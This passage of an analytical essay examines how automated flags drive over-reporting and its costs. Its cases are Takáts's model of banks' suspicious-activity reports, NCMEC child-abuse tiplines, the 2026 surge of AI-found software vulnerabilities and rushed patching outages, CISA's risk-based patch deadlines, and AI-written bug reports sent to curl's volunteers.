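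Scores can influence decisions without a rule like Allegheny's, although perhaps less strongly. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but were unlikely to change their decisions to match. In the Colorado trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a team heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone consulted the score, then talked until everyone agreed. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, possibly because it freed staff to focus on other details of the allegations. A county could therefore reasonably try giving staff the score without the default before making high scores harder to dismiss.

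Allegheny County said in 2024 that it planned to tell screeners which kinds of override improved their decisions and which kinds worsened them. This would be more useful than a monthly count, which doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

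## Banks and online platforms that report whatever their filters flag

Allegheny's screeners and caseworkers work for the same county, so caseworkers who received weak reports could complain to the supervisor who sent them. Banks and online platforms send their flags to outside authorities, who have less influence over the sender. US law requires both to report certain suspicions. The government can fine them for failing to report but rarely acts against them for reporting too much.

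### Two duties to report

Banks run software that flags unusual transactions, and an employee then decides whether to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to guidance FinCEN issued with other regulators (FinCEN, 2025), a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if, for example, it has reason to suspect that a customer designed a transaction of at least $5,000 to avoid other reporting rules. The bank generally has 30 days to file. Investigators from hundreds of agencies can then search the reports.

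FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, in three cases including one against TD Bank (FinCEN, 2026). Banks face no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent customer. The customer is also unlikely to find out, because the law forbids the bank to tell them.

Online platforms report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes the reports to police around the world. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it. The law does not require them to look for these crimes, but many scan what users upload. Some software compares each file's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with those of known abuse images. Other software estimates whether a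 new image shows abuse, and this method is more prone to error.

### How a higher fine can make reports useless

Takáts (2011) made the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* and showed how more reports can mean less information. In a 2006 draft that sets out the model in detail, Takáts mentions a well-publicised false report about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, that helped prompt the work.

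In the model, a money transfer is either laundering or legal. A bank that pays to monitor the transfer sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is correct with probability δ, which is more than one-half. The bank can't pass on everything it knows about the customer, so the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

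If a share α of transfers is laundering, the chance of laundering after a high signal is simply the precision from the opening section, with a base rate of α, a detection rate of δ and a false alarm rate of 1 − δ. The chance after a low signal is the risk q that the bank takes by staying silent about a transfer that looks harmless:

q = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Let I be the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer, F the fine and c the cost of a report. The bank stays silent only while

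qIF ≤ c

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 18 of the 20 and for 98 of the 980 legal transfers. If the bank reports only those, it files 116 reports with a precision of about 16%. The other 884 transfers include two cases of laundering.

The government investigates harder where laundering is more likely. In this example, its chance of uncovering a case is five times the probability that the transfer is laundering. That chance is about 78% for reported transfers and 1.1% for the rest, so it would prosecute about 14 of the 20 cases.

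Monitoring costs the bank $1 per transfer and a report costs $100. When the signal is low, an unreported transfer leads to a fine about once in 39,000 times. The bank will therefore report these transfers only if the fine exceeds roughly $3.9 million. It then reports all 1,000 transfers, so the government cannot tell which ones looked suspicious.

| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does | Reports | Cases prosecuted |
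|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor | 0 | 2 |
| About $62,000 to $3.9 million | Reports high signals | 116 | 14 |
| Above $3.9 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 2 |

A very high fine therefore leads to no more prosecutions than no fine at all, and the bank has spent $101,000 on monitoring and filing. The drop from 14 to two is partly because the government investigates less when it has no good leads. But even if it spent as much on investigations as before, it would uncover only about five cases.

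Real banks see degrees of suspicion, so they would normally lower their reporting threshold gradually as fines rise, like the reviewer in the earlier example who became more afraid of misses. The extreme case still shows why each bank's caution harms the others. An extra report protects the bank that files it but makes every other report a little harder to find.

In the model, fines should also fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating harder, which makes not reporting riskier for the bank at any given fine. If laundering became a quarter more harmful in the example, the highest workable fine would fall from $3.9 million to about $3.1 million. A legislature alarmed by terrorist financing would probably raise fines instead.

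### The evidence and the remedies

Takáts thinks something like this happened in the United States around 2000. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

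This fits the model but doesn't confirm it. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fine of this kind, though other penalties had been rising since 1996. Investigators may also have moved to terrorism cases after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the policy proposals as suggestions for debate.

Later evidence from Italy is less favourable to the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This contradicts the idea that pressure always produces low-quality reports. It is still compatible with the model, in which pressure helps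 up to a point, since Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

Takáts suggests lower fines, or a period free of fines for banks that report well. The other remedy is a fee for each report, which would charge the bank for making other banks' reports less useful. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changed banks' behaviour without adding much to their total costs.

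A fee would matter most if software made reports very cheap. If a report in the example cost 10 cents instead of $100, while monitoring still cost $1, the bank would monitor only if it faced a fine of at least about $5,000. But any fine above about $3,900 would make it report everything, so no fine would work. Adding a $1 fee would make any fine between roughly $5,500 and $43,000 effective again.

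AI could bring about this situation. Thomson Reuters warns that AI agents will cause a surge in suspicious activity reports (SARs) and may add more noise than useful intelligence. But if AI cuts the cost of monitoring as much as the cost of writing reports, banks could become better at picking out suspicious customers without having more reason to report everyone.

### The paperwork for not reporting

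Fines are only part of a bank's incentive to file, because deciding not to file can also create paperwork. A bank that clears a flag may want a written explanation in case an examiner later asks why. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes Treasury under secretary John Hurley acknowledging the industry's complaint that documenting decisions not to file is "increasingly onerous".

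This paperwork has the same effect as making reports cheaper. If explaining a decision not to report costs the bank $60, filing a $100 report costs it only $40 more. In the example, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything then drops from $3.9 million to about $1.6 million.

The October 2025 guidance tries to reduce the work of deciding not to file a SAR. It says banks have no duty to document that decision, and those that choose to can usually write a short statement. It also says that a cash transaction close to $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash automatically, is not enough by itself to require a SAR. Nor do banks have to separately review a customer after each SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. Announcing the guidance, Hurley said that SARs should not be "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN's press release).

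The guidance does not change the law or the fines, so its effect may be small. A compliance officer who clears a flag without writing a note will have no record of the reasons if the customer turns out to be a launderer. Cautious banks will probably keep writing notes, though perhaps shorter ones.

Filing also takes time. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks reported spending an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The survey came from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome. If the figure is roughly right, much of the time presumably goes into investigating the customer. A bank must also do much of that work to clear a flag, so not filing may save only a modest amount of time.

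### What investigators do with the reports

Banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The fiscal year ended nine days before the new guidance came out, so these figures don't measure its effect.

It is hard to tell how many SARs are useful. A Bank Policy Institute study found that only about 4% of the SARs that banks filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement, but that figure is old and comes from the industry. In FinCEN's latest review, about 20,000 SARs named subjects of FBI investigations in five major programmes, or 0.4% of a year's filings. But many other agencies use the database, and a report may become useful years later.

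FinCEN's figures on use are more encouraging. Authorised agencies searched its data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. Of the investigations opened by the criminal branch of the tax service, 11.7% began with a bank's filing, usually a SAR. In 88.6% of them, the main subject had at least one filing. That doesn't mean the filing helped, since the total includes routine reports of large cash payments, but it shows that investigators use the database to look up information as well as to find new cases.

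Takáts's model leaves out investigators' searches of past reports by name. A useless alarm wastes an investigator's time, but an unremarkable report in a searchable database does little harm until someone looks up the name. The search helps only if the report contains useful information. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer recalls that many SARs were based on cash activity or unusual but lawful conduct, and often left out information that investigators needed.

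The government has moved some way towards Takáts's first remedy. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that a bank with an established compliance programme should face significant supervisory action only for significant or systemic failures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. FinCEN also wants to reduce banks' fear of enforcement when they try AI tools. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported in October that people still disagreed about whether the proposed changes would make supervision smarter or weaker.

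### More than 21 million reports about children

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of them. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, to police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. Some of the others were still accurate and useful, since a report about an old image can identify someone who is sharing it.

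More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC also labelled more than 4.5 million reports "informational", meaning that the company sent too little information or that the image was already circulating widely.

Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in data for training AI. None contained information about an offender or victim that police could act on. Sending them may have been the cautious choice for Amazon, but it left NCMEC with little idea of where to start.

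NCMEC names 12 companies for which more than half of the reports lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. Besides Amazon AI Services, they include Character Technologies, Grindr, X.AI and Zoom. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, says the Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, over inadequate reporting. The eight companies had sent about 17 million reports, many without essential details.

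Police and charities that handle these cases have also complained that they can't keep up with the volume, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026). AI-generated images make this worse, because investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a free tool to help vetted organisations tell these images from real ones. Some AI-generated images involve real victims, so investigators could not safely set aside every report the tool labels "synthetic".

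Changes in the law can quickly increase the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to report to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC believes it is now getting a more realistic picture of how common trafficking is. That may be right, but companies would also have sent more reports if they had become more afraid of missing a case. To separate the two explanations, NCMEC would need to publish the share of reports in each category that proved correct.

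### When nobody at the company has looked

An unchecked report can be slower to use as well as less informative. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images attached to a man's emails to files that Google employees had previously identified as child abuse. Google reported him to NCMEC without anyone opening the attachments. NCMEC forwarded the report to police in San Diego, where an officer opened the images without a warrant. The officer's description of the images helped police get warrants to search the man's email account and home.

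The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already examined something, police can usually examine the same thing without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, held that the officer had gone further than Google because he saw what the images showed, while Google had only a match and a label. It ruled the search unlawful and overturned the conviction.

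The match was probably reliable. NCMEC's analysts, for example, review an abuse image at least three times before NCMEC shares its hash with companies. The Wilson ruling can therefore require a warrant even when hardly anyone doubts the flag. Other federal appeals courts had earlier allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, so the rule depends partly on where a case arises.

The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media* summarises reporting by The Guardian that getting a warrant for an automated report can take days or weeks, and that evidence may disappear in the meantime. Such reports often lack the specific details police need to get one. If someone at the company has viewed the material, investigators can open it straight away. A company that skips this check to report sooner may therefore delay the police.

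A company has good reasons not to check every file. The reports in 2025 contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Viewing each one for a minute would take about 500 people working full time for a year, and the work is distressing. Viewing each distinct image once would not solve the legal problem, because a court may ask whether anyone opened the particular user's copy. Congress can't easily order companies to look, because courts might then treat them as part of the government and require a warrant for their own searches.

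The company could first check the files where a check would help most. A new image of an unknown child is more urgent than a picture that has circulated for 20 years, and the software is more likely to be wrong about the new image. An employee who views it can correct a false alarm or, if the flag is correct, spare the police a delay.

### The case for reporting too much

A company that waits to report until it is sure will sometimes leave a child with an abuser. If NCMEC spent two minutes sorting each of its 21.3 million reports by hand, it would spend about 13 hours for every urgent one it found. Few people would think that too much for a child in danger. But this assumes that NCMEC has enough staff. If it could read only half of the reports and had no way to choose among them, it would miss about half of the urgent ones.

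From December 2020, EU law prevented platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material until lawmakers created an exception, which expired on 3 April 2026. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* says that reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% before the exception was created. The fall does not show how many children went without help, but at least some of the missing reports would probably have been useful.

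The receiver may also be better at sorting reports than the sender. A bank sees one customer's payments, while FinCEN can connect them with reports from other banks. NCMEC can similarly recognise an image that several platforms have reported. Its software identifies files its analysts have already labelled, so the analysts can concentrate on new ones. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. A platform that held back every doubtful report might withhold a detail that would connect other reports.

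This argument is strongest when the sender includes what it knows. Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved their reports in early 2026, and NCMEC says it could then make more useful referrals to police or ask hosting companies to remove the material. The companies could therefore have supplied some of the missing information earlier. When they leave it out, they shift the work of checking to NCMEC and the police, much as people who send unverified AI bug reports shift it to the volunteers who maintain software. Requiring companies to report a location, an account and whether anyone had viewed the file, when they have that information, would reduce this work without asking them to stay silent about a child who might be in danger.

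## Software flaws found by AI and the rush to patch them in 2026

A platform can send a doubtful report to NCMEC and leave the rest to someone else, but an organisation that learns of a weakness in its own software has to change the software, which can itself cause damage.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. After the software's maker releases a patch, every organisation that runs the software has to install it, which often requires a restart.

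A patch can break a working system because other programs may depend on the behaviour the patch changes. Suppose attackers can crash a program by sending it a very long message, so its maker issues a patch that rejects messages above a certain length. If a bank's payment system has sent long but harmless messages to that program for ten years, its payments will stop. The programmers who wrote the patch may not have known the bank's system existed. Restarting a machine to install a patch can also expose an old fault, and a patched machine may be unable to communicate with unpatched ones.

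### How many flaws there are and how many matter

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that companies and governments have been unable to fix software flaws as quickly as AI finds them since April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, roughly eight times the 170 or so fixed a year earlier. For November, the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 fixes, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, so the size of the increase depends a lot on the month. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

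Attackers are known to have used only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The true number must be higher, because victims don't always find out how an attacker got in. Some flaws may also have stayed harmless only because people patched them in time.

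The precision of these flags depends on what counts as a correct one. Precision may be high if a flag only has to identify a real flaw, since somebody has usually confirmed a flaw before it gets a public entry. It is nearer to 1% or 2% if a flag counts as correct only when attackers go on to exploit the flaw. A security team that treats every confirmed flaw as an emergency is using the first definition where the second would be more useful.

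More patches also mean more outages, even if each patch is no riskier than before. At a hypothetical rate of one serious outage per 2,000 patches, an organisation that installs 170 patches in a month has about an 8% chance of at least one such outage, and one that installs 1,400 has about a 50% chance. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so the number of installations grows more slowly than the number of fixes, but haste makes each installation riskier.

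The surge in patches prompted by AI may not last. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that it had peaked. Microsoft's slightly lower November figure fits that, though one month is not enough to establish a trend.

### What failed between 12 and 17 November

In the space of six days, outages hit several large American companies and two government agencies. The causes they gave were quite different.

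| Date | Organisation | Cause it gave | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic | Defect came with an earlier network fix of unstated purpose |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Faulty installation of a new router | None found |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Senator's office and unnamed sources blame patches |
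| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None stated |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | None stated |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Trouble during scheduled maintenance | Intelligence director blames patches |

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a defect in servers that handle traffic for its email service. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding under load.

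Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the defect came with a network fix Microsoft had been deploying since the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, and it denied that AI or AI agents had caused the outage. A fix deployed over months is a poor example of a rushed patch, but it does show the limits of testing, because a trial of a week or two would probably not have reproduced that combination of conditions. However, Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that the company had seen the bug before.

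The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. It counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it said the stop did not directly cause all of them. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed ageing equipment. One suspected source was a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router.

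L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker said its device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer". On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House panel that a bad installation on a flawed fibre line caused the ground stop, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). They disagree about who was at fault, but they all describe an equipment upgrade, and nobody has tied the ground stop to a flaw found by AI.

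The clearest case of a patch going wrong was at the National Security Agency (NSA), the largest US spy agency. In October, AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and governments urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, including at the NSA.

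The evidence about the banks is weaker. JPMorgan said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems, which neither confirms nor rules out a patch as the cause. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Stanciuc recounts a Washington Sun report in which three sources said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing.

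These two accounts may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard the explanation in the same conversations. The explanation also suits the banks, because a bank that broke its own systems while fixing a dangerous flaw sounds more diligent than one that made a mistake. It may still be true, but a technical report like Microsoft's would be much better evidence.

### What "not connected" means

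On 18 November the administration said it saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity or a malign actor behind the outages (The White House, *No Indication of a Cyberattack*, 2026). Clayton told a House committee the same day that nothing indicated the outages were related. Findings published since support this, at least for Microsoft and the FAA, whose failures had separate and fairly ordinary causes.

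Officials had changed their story, which made the statement harder to believe. Before the hearing, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that AI might have been responsible (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). At the hearing, he was "98 percent confident" that no adversary was involved.

Outages with no common attacker can still stem from a common pressure. Clayton told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading faster and should expect some trouble as a result. Faster patching could well explain the outage at the NSA and perhaps those at the banks. On the present evidence, it doesn't explain the two outages that probably affected the most people, so the claim that AI-driven patching caused the whole week of failures is too strong.

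### Checking the flaw and checking the fix

A team that receives a warning about its software has to find out both whether the flaw is real and serious in its own systems and whether the patch is safe to install there.

A flaw is often quicker to check than its patch. When a patch comes from the software's maker, someone has already confirmed that the flaw exists, so the team only has to work out whether it runs the affected part and whether an attacker could reach it. To check the patch, the team has to install it on a copy of the system, restart the copy and run normal work through it. The team can also install the patch on a few real machines first and keep a way to undo it.

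A team can be right about a flaw and still cause an outage by patching it. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids drew a similar distinction. His patient might have had sepsis and still been in danger from the treatment.

Testing the patch seems to be the check that gets cut short in a rush. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems "within hours", often without the full testing cycle. Both men work in the industry and are describing a general pattern, so their remarks don't establish what happened at any particular bank.

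Sorting patches carefully by whether they can wait leaves more time to test the ones that can't. Suppose a team has 1,400 hours a month to install 1,400 patches, or one hour for each. If it spends ten minutes sorting each patch and finds that 80% can wait for a scheduled upgrade, it has more than four hours to test each of the other 280. The 80% is an invented figure, but it isn't unreasonable, given how few flaws are known to have been used in attacks.

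### A breach looks negligent and an outage looks unlucky

Patch release dates are public, so after a breach anyone can count the days a company waited. In 2017 attackers got into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose patch had been available for about two months. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with US authorities. A manager would find it hard to defend that delay by saying that most flaws never lead to an attack, even though this is true.

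An outage is easier to explain away than a breach. President Trump said of the November failures, "Things like that happen. It's fine" (Matthews, 2026, *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*). A company whose service fails for three hours during a security update can also say it was protecting its customers, and some of them will be grateful.

But the aftermath in November doesn't fully fit this picture, because an outage attracts plenty of blame when enough people see it, as does a false gun alert that ends with a boy in handcuffs. House and Senate committees arranged hearings on the ground stop, the transportation secretary faulted L3Harris for being slow to find the problem, and Bedford said, "I take full responsibility for it". The federal banking regulator sent banks questions about their outages. AP's *White House replaces Sean Cairncross as national cyber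 director amid widespread outages* (2026) reports that the White House also replaced its national cyber director on 19 November, though the timing alone doesn't show that the outages were the reason.

The incentive to rush is probably strongest for ordinary patches on ordinary systems, where a failure would annoy a few thousand people for an afternoon. It also depends on who decides. In many companies, the security staff answer for breaches and a separate operations team answers for outages. If the security staff can order a patch without the operations team's agreement, they have more reason to rush, because the operations team has to repair any outage the patch causes.

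Companies that rush to patch may fear blame or honestly worry about attackers, and the two motives are hard to separate. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about a theoretical breach was prompting a "rush to eliminate" vulnerabilities, but that anxiety could reflect either motive. A company's own records would be better evidence. A company that rushed patches for flaws attackers could easily reach and tested the rest was probably weighing the danger, while self-protection better explains rushing whichever flaws appeared in the monthly figures for the board.

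### When waiting is the bigger risk

The case for patching at once is that attackers have the same tools. They can also compare the patched version of a program with the old one to see what changed, which tells them where to look for the flaw. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to do this, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. A flaw may therefore become more dangerous on the day its patch comes out.

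Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting it collapse. He expects the disruption to fade as people work through the backlog of old flaws. The comparison suits flaws that attackers are already using. For most of the others, nobody yet knows whether the flawed code will ever run, and an untested patch may bring the system down.

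The decision turns on how likely an attack is during the time the test takes, a cost that the comparison in the opening section mostly left out. Let h be the chance per day that an attacker gets in through the flaw, t the number of days a test takes, B the harm of a breach, O the harm of an outage, and r the amount by which testing lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage. Waiting adds thB in expected harm from attackers and saves rO in expected harm from outages. Testing first is therefore worthwhile only while

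h < rO / (tB)

Suppose a breach does 20 times as much harm as an outage, and five days of testing a patch cuts the chance of an outage from 1% to 0.2%. A company should test first if the daily chance of an attack is below 0.008%, or one in 12,500.

For an average flaw, the risk of attack is probably low enough to allow five days of testing before patching. If 1.4% of flaws lead to attacks and those attacks are spread evenly over a year, the daily chance is about one in 27,000, even on the pessimistic assumption that every such attack hits the company. For a flaw that attackers are already using against machines like the company's, the daily chance might be one in 100. That is more than a hundred times the limit for justifying the delay, so five days of testing would be reckless.

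The assumption that attacks are spread evenly over time favours waiting, but it may be wrong. If all the attacks came in the first five days after a patch, the daily chance for an average flaw would rise to about one in 370, and the company should install everything immediately. If each of those attacks reached only one company in 50, however, it should still test first. Without good figures on how soon attacks begin and how many organisations they reach, reasonable people will disagree about the average flaw, though they should find it much easier to agree about flaws at the extremes.

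During the same weeks, someone breached an unclassified CIA system, and researchers found malicious code in scripts from the software company Optimizely associated with 178 organisations. Neither case may have involved an unpatched flaw, but a security team that saw both would have had a hard time arguing for checking AI-flagged issues before acting on them.

Many organisations also still patch too little. Tenable, a security company, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that the share of known exploited vulnerabilities that organisations had fully fixed was 38% in 2024 and fell in 2025. Most of the flaws that attackers were known to use therefore remained open somewhere in the organisations studied. Acting on every flag at once would be a poor way to fix this, because a team busy with harmless flaws will take longer to reach the dangerous ones.

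### The US government's deadlines

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects the civilian networks of the US government. In June 2026 it ordered federal agencies to sort vulnerabilities by danger. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, asks four questions about each one:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used?
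- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which follow a fairly simple pattern.

| Risk factors that apply | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known attacks, alone or with one other factor | 14 days |
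| Public exposure, with either automation or total control | 14 days |
| Automation and total control | 60 days |
| Public exposure alone, or automation alone | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or no factor | Next scheduled major upgrade |

The questions roughly match the quantities in the formula above. Exposure, known attacks and automation all raise the daily chance of an attack, and total control raises the harm of a breach.

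BOD 26-04 requires agencies to fix the worst flaws in three days. The two directives it builds on, from 2019 and 2021, generally allowed about two weeks for the most urgent ones. BOD 26-04 also lets agencies leave the lowest-risk flaws until they next rebuild the machine. In its announcement, CISA (2026) wrote of "deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities", and in the directive it rejects treating all vulnerabilities and systems equally.

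That permission could matter as much as the deadlines. An administrator who postpones patching a flaw that looks harmless can point to a federal table if something goes wrong, much as a Kentucky judge could point to the state's recommendation. CISA also publishes answers to three of the four questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency usually has to work out only whether its own machine is exposed. This saves hundreds of organisations from repeating the same checks.

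Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that patching deadlines change with the facts about a flaw and the machine it affects. If attackers can automate an attack that gives them partial control, and are already using it, an agency has three days to patch an exposed machine, or 14 if it takes the machine off the public network. The longer deadline gives the agency time to test the patch, provided it can do without the connection. If the flaw gives attackers total control, the deadline stays at three days even when the machine is off the public network.

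For the most dangerous flaws, CISA also wants agencies to check whether an intruder has already broken in. This applies when attackers are known to use a flaw that gives them total control, and either the flaw is exposed or attacks on it can be automated. The guidance tells agencies to collect evidence before they patch, because a restart would wipe the machine's memory. Even in an emergency, installing a patch immediately can therefore be a mistake, because it would fix the flaw but destroy the best evidence that someone had already used it.

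None of the four questions is about the patch, so a flaw in a forgotten web page and a flaw in the software that pays pensions can have the same three-day deadline, although a bad patch to the pension software would do far more damage. According to Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), agencies can contact CISA if they would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch. The law firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. It adds that the information an agency needs may be incomplete and that some flaws have no patch yet.

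A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, that the agency encourages "all entities", including those outside the federal government, to treat the directive as best practice. The directive's table includes longer deadlines as well as short ones, but a nervous company might copy only the three-day deadline.

Cloud providers have less choice, because FedRAMP, the government's certification programme for cloud services, made its own version of the rules compulsory from 7 December 2026, the day the directive's deadlines begin for agencies. FedRAMP (2026) requires providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. In CISA's table, that assumption alone would shorten the deadline from 14 days to three for an exposed flaw that gives an attacker total control. Providers can sometimes block the attack by other means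 instead of installing a full fix, which is useful when the patch is untested.

After 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any cloud service that does not follow the rules. It also says providers should act "much faster" than the maximum times allowed. Its notice sets no comparable penalty for an outage caused by a hasty patch, so providers have good reason to patch before testing.

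The directive probably had little to do with the November outages. Its deadlines had not started, it does not bind banks, and it exempts national security systems like the NSA's classified network. Its effect on outages should become visible in 2027 if agencies record how often patches installed within three days fail compared with patches they had longer to test.

### Reports that land on volunteers

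Much of the world's software relies on free programs that small groups maintain, often without pay. Anyone can report a vulnerability to them, and an AI system can now write a convincing report in seconds. The maintainers can't safely ignore the report, and they can't act on it without understanding it, so they have to do the first check.

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described a real vulnerability. About a fifth looked like worthless AI output. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report.

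At those rates, a single report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, though its sender might have spent a few minutes on it. With 19 unfounded reports for every sound one, curl's volunteers would spend 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability they found.

In January 2026, the curl project received seven security reports within 16 hours. Some usefully identified real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. An ordinary bug can wait for the next release, while a vulnerability requires secrecy, a quick fix and a public warning. A maintainer who accepted every report at face value would have thousands of organisations updating urgently for bugs that posed no security risk.

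Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of that month, to remove one reason for sending poor ones. Stenberg does not object to AI as such, and in 2025 he praised a list of problems that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. Rogers knew enough to judge what the tools had produced. All these figures also predate Mythos. Newer models may well have raised the share of correct reports, but a volunteer who receives five times as many correct reports still has to find time to fix the flaws.

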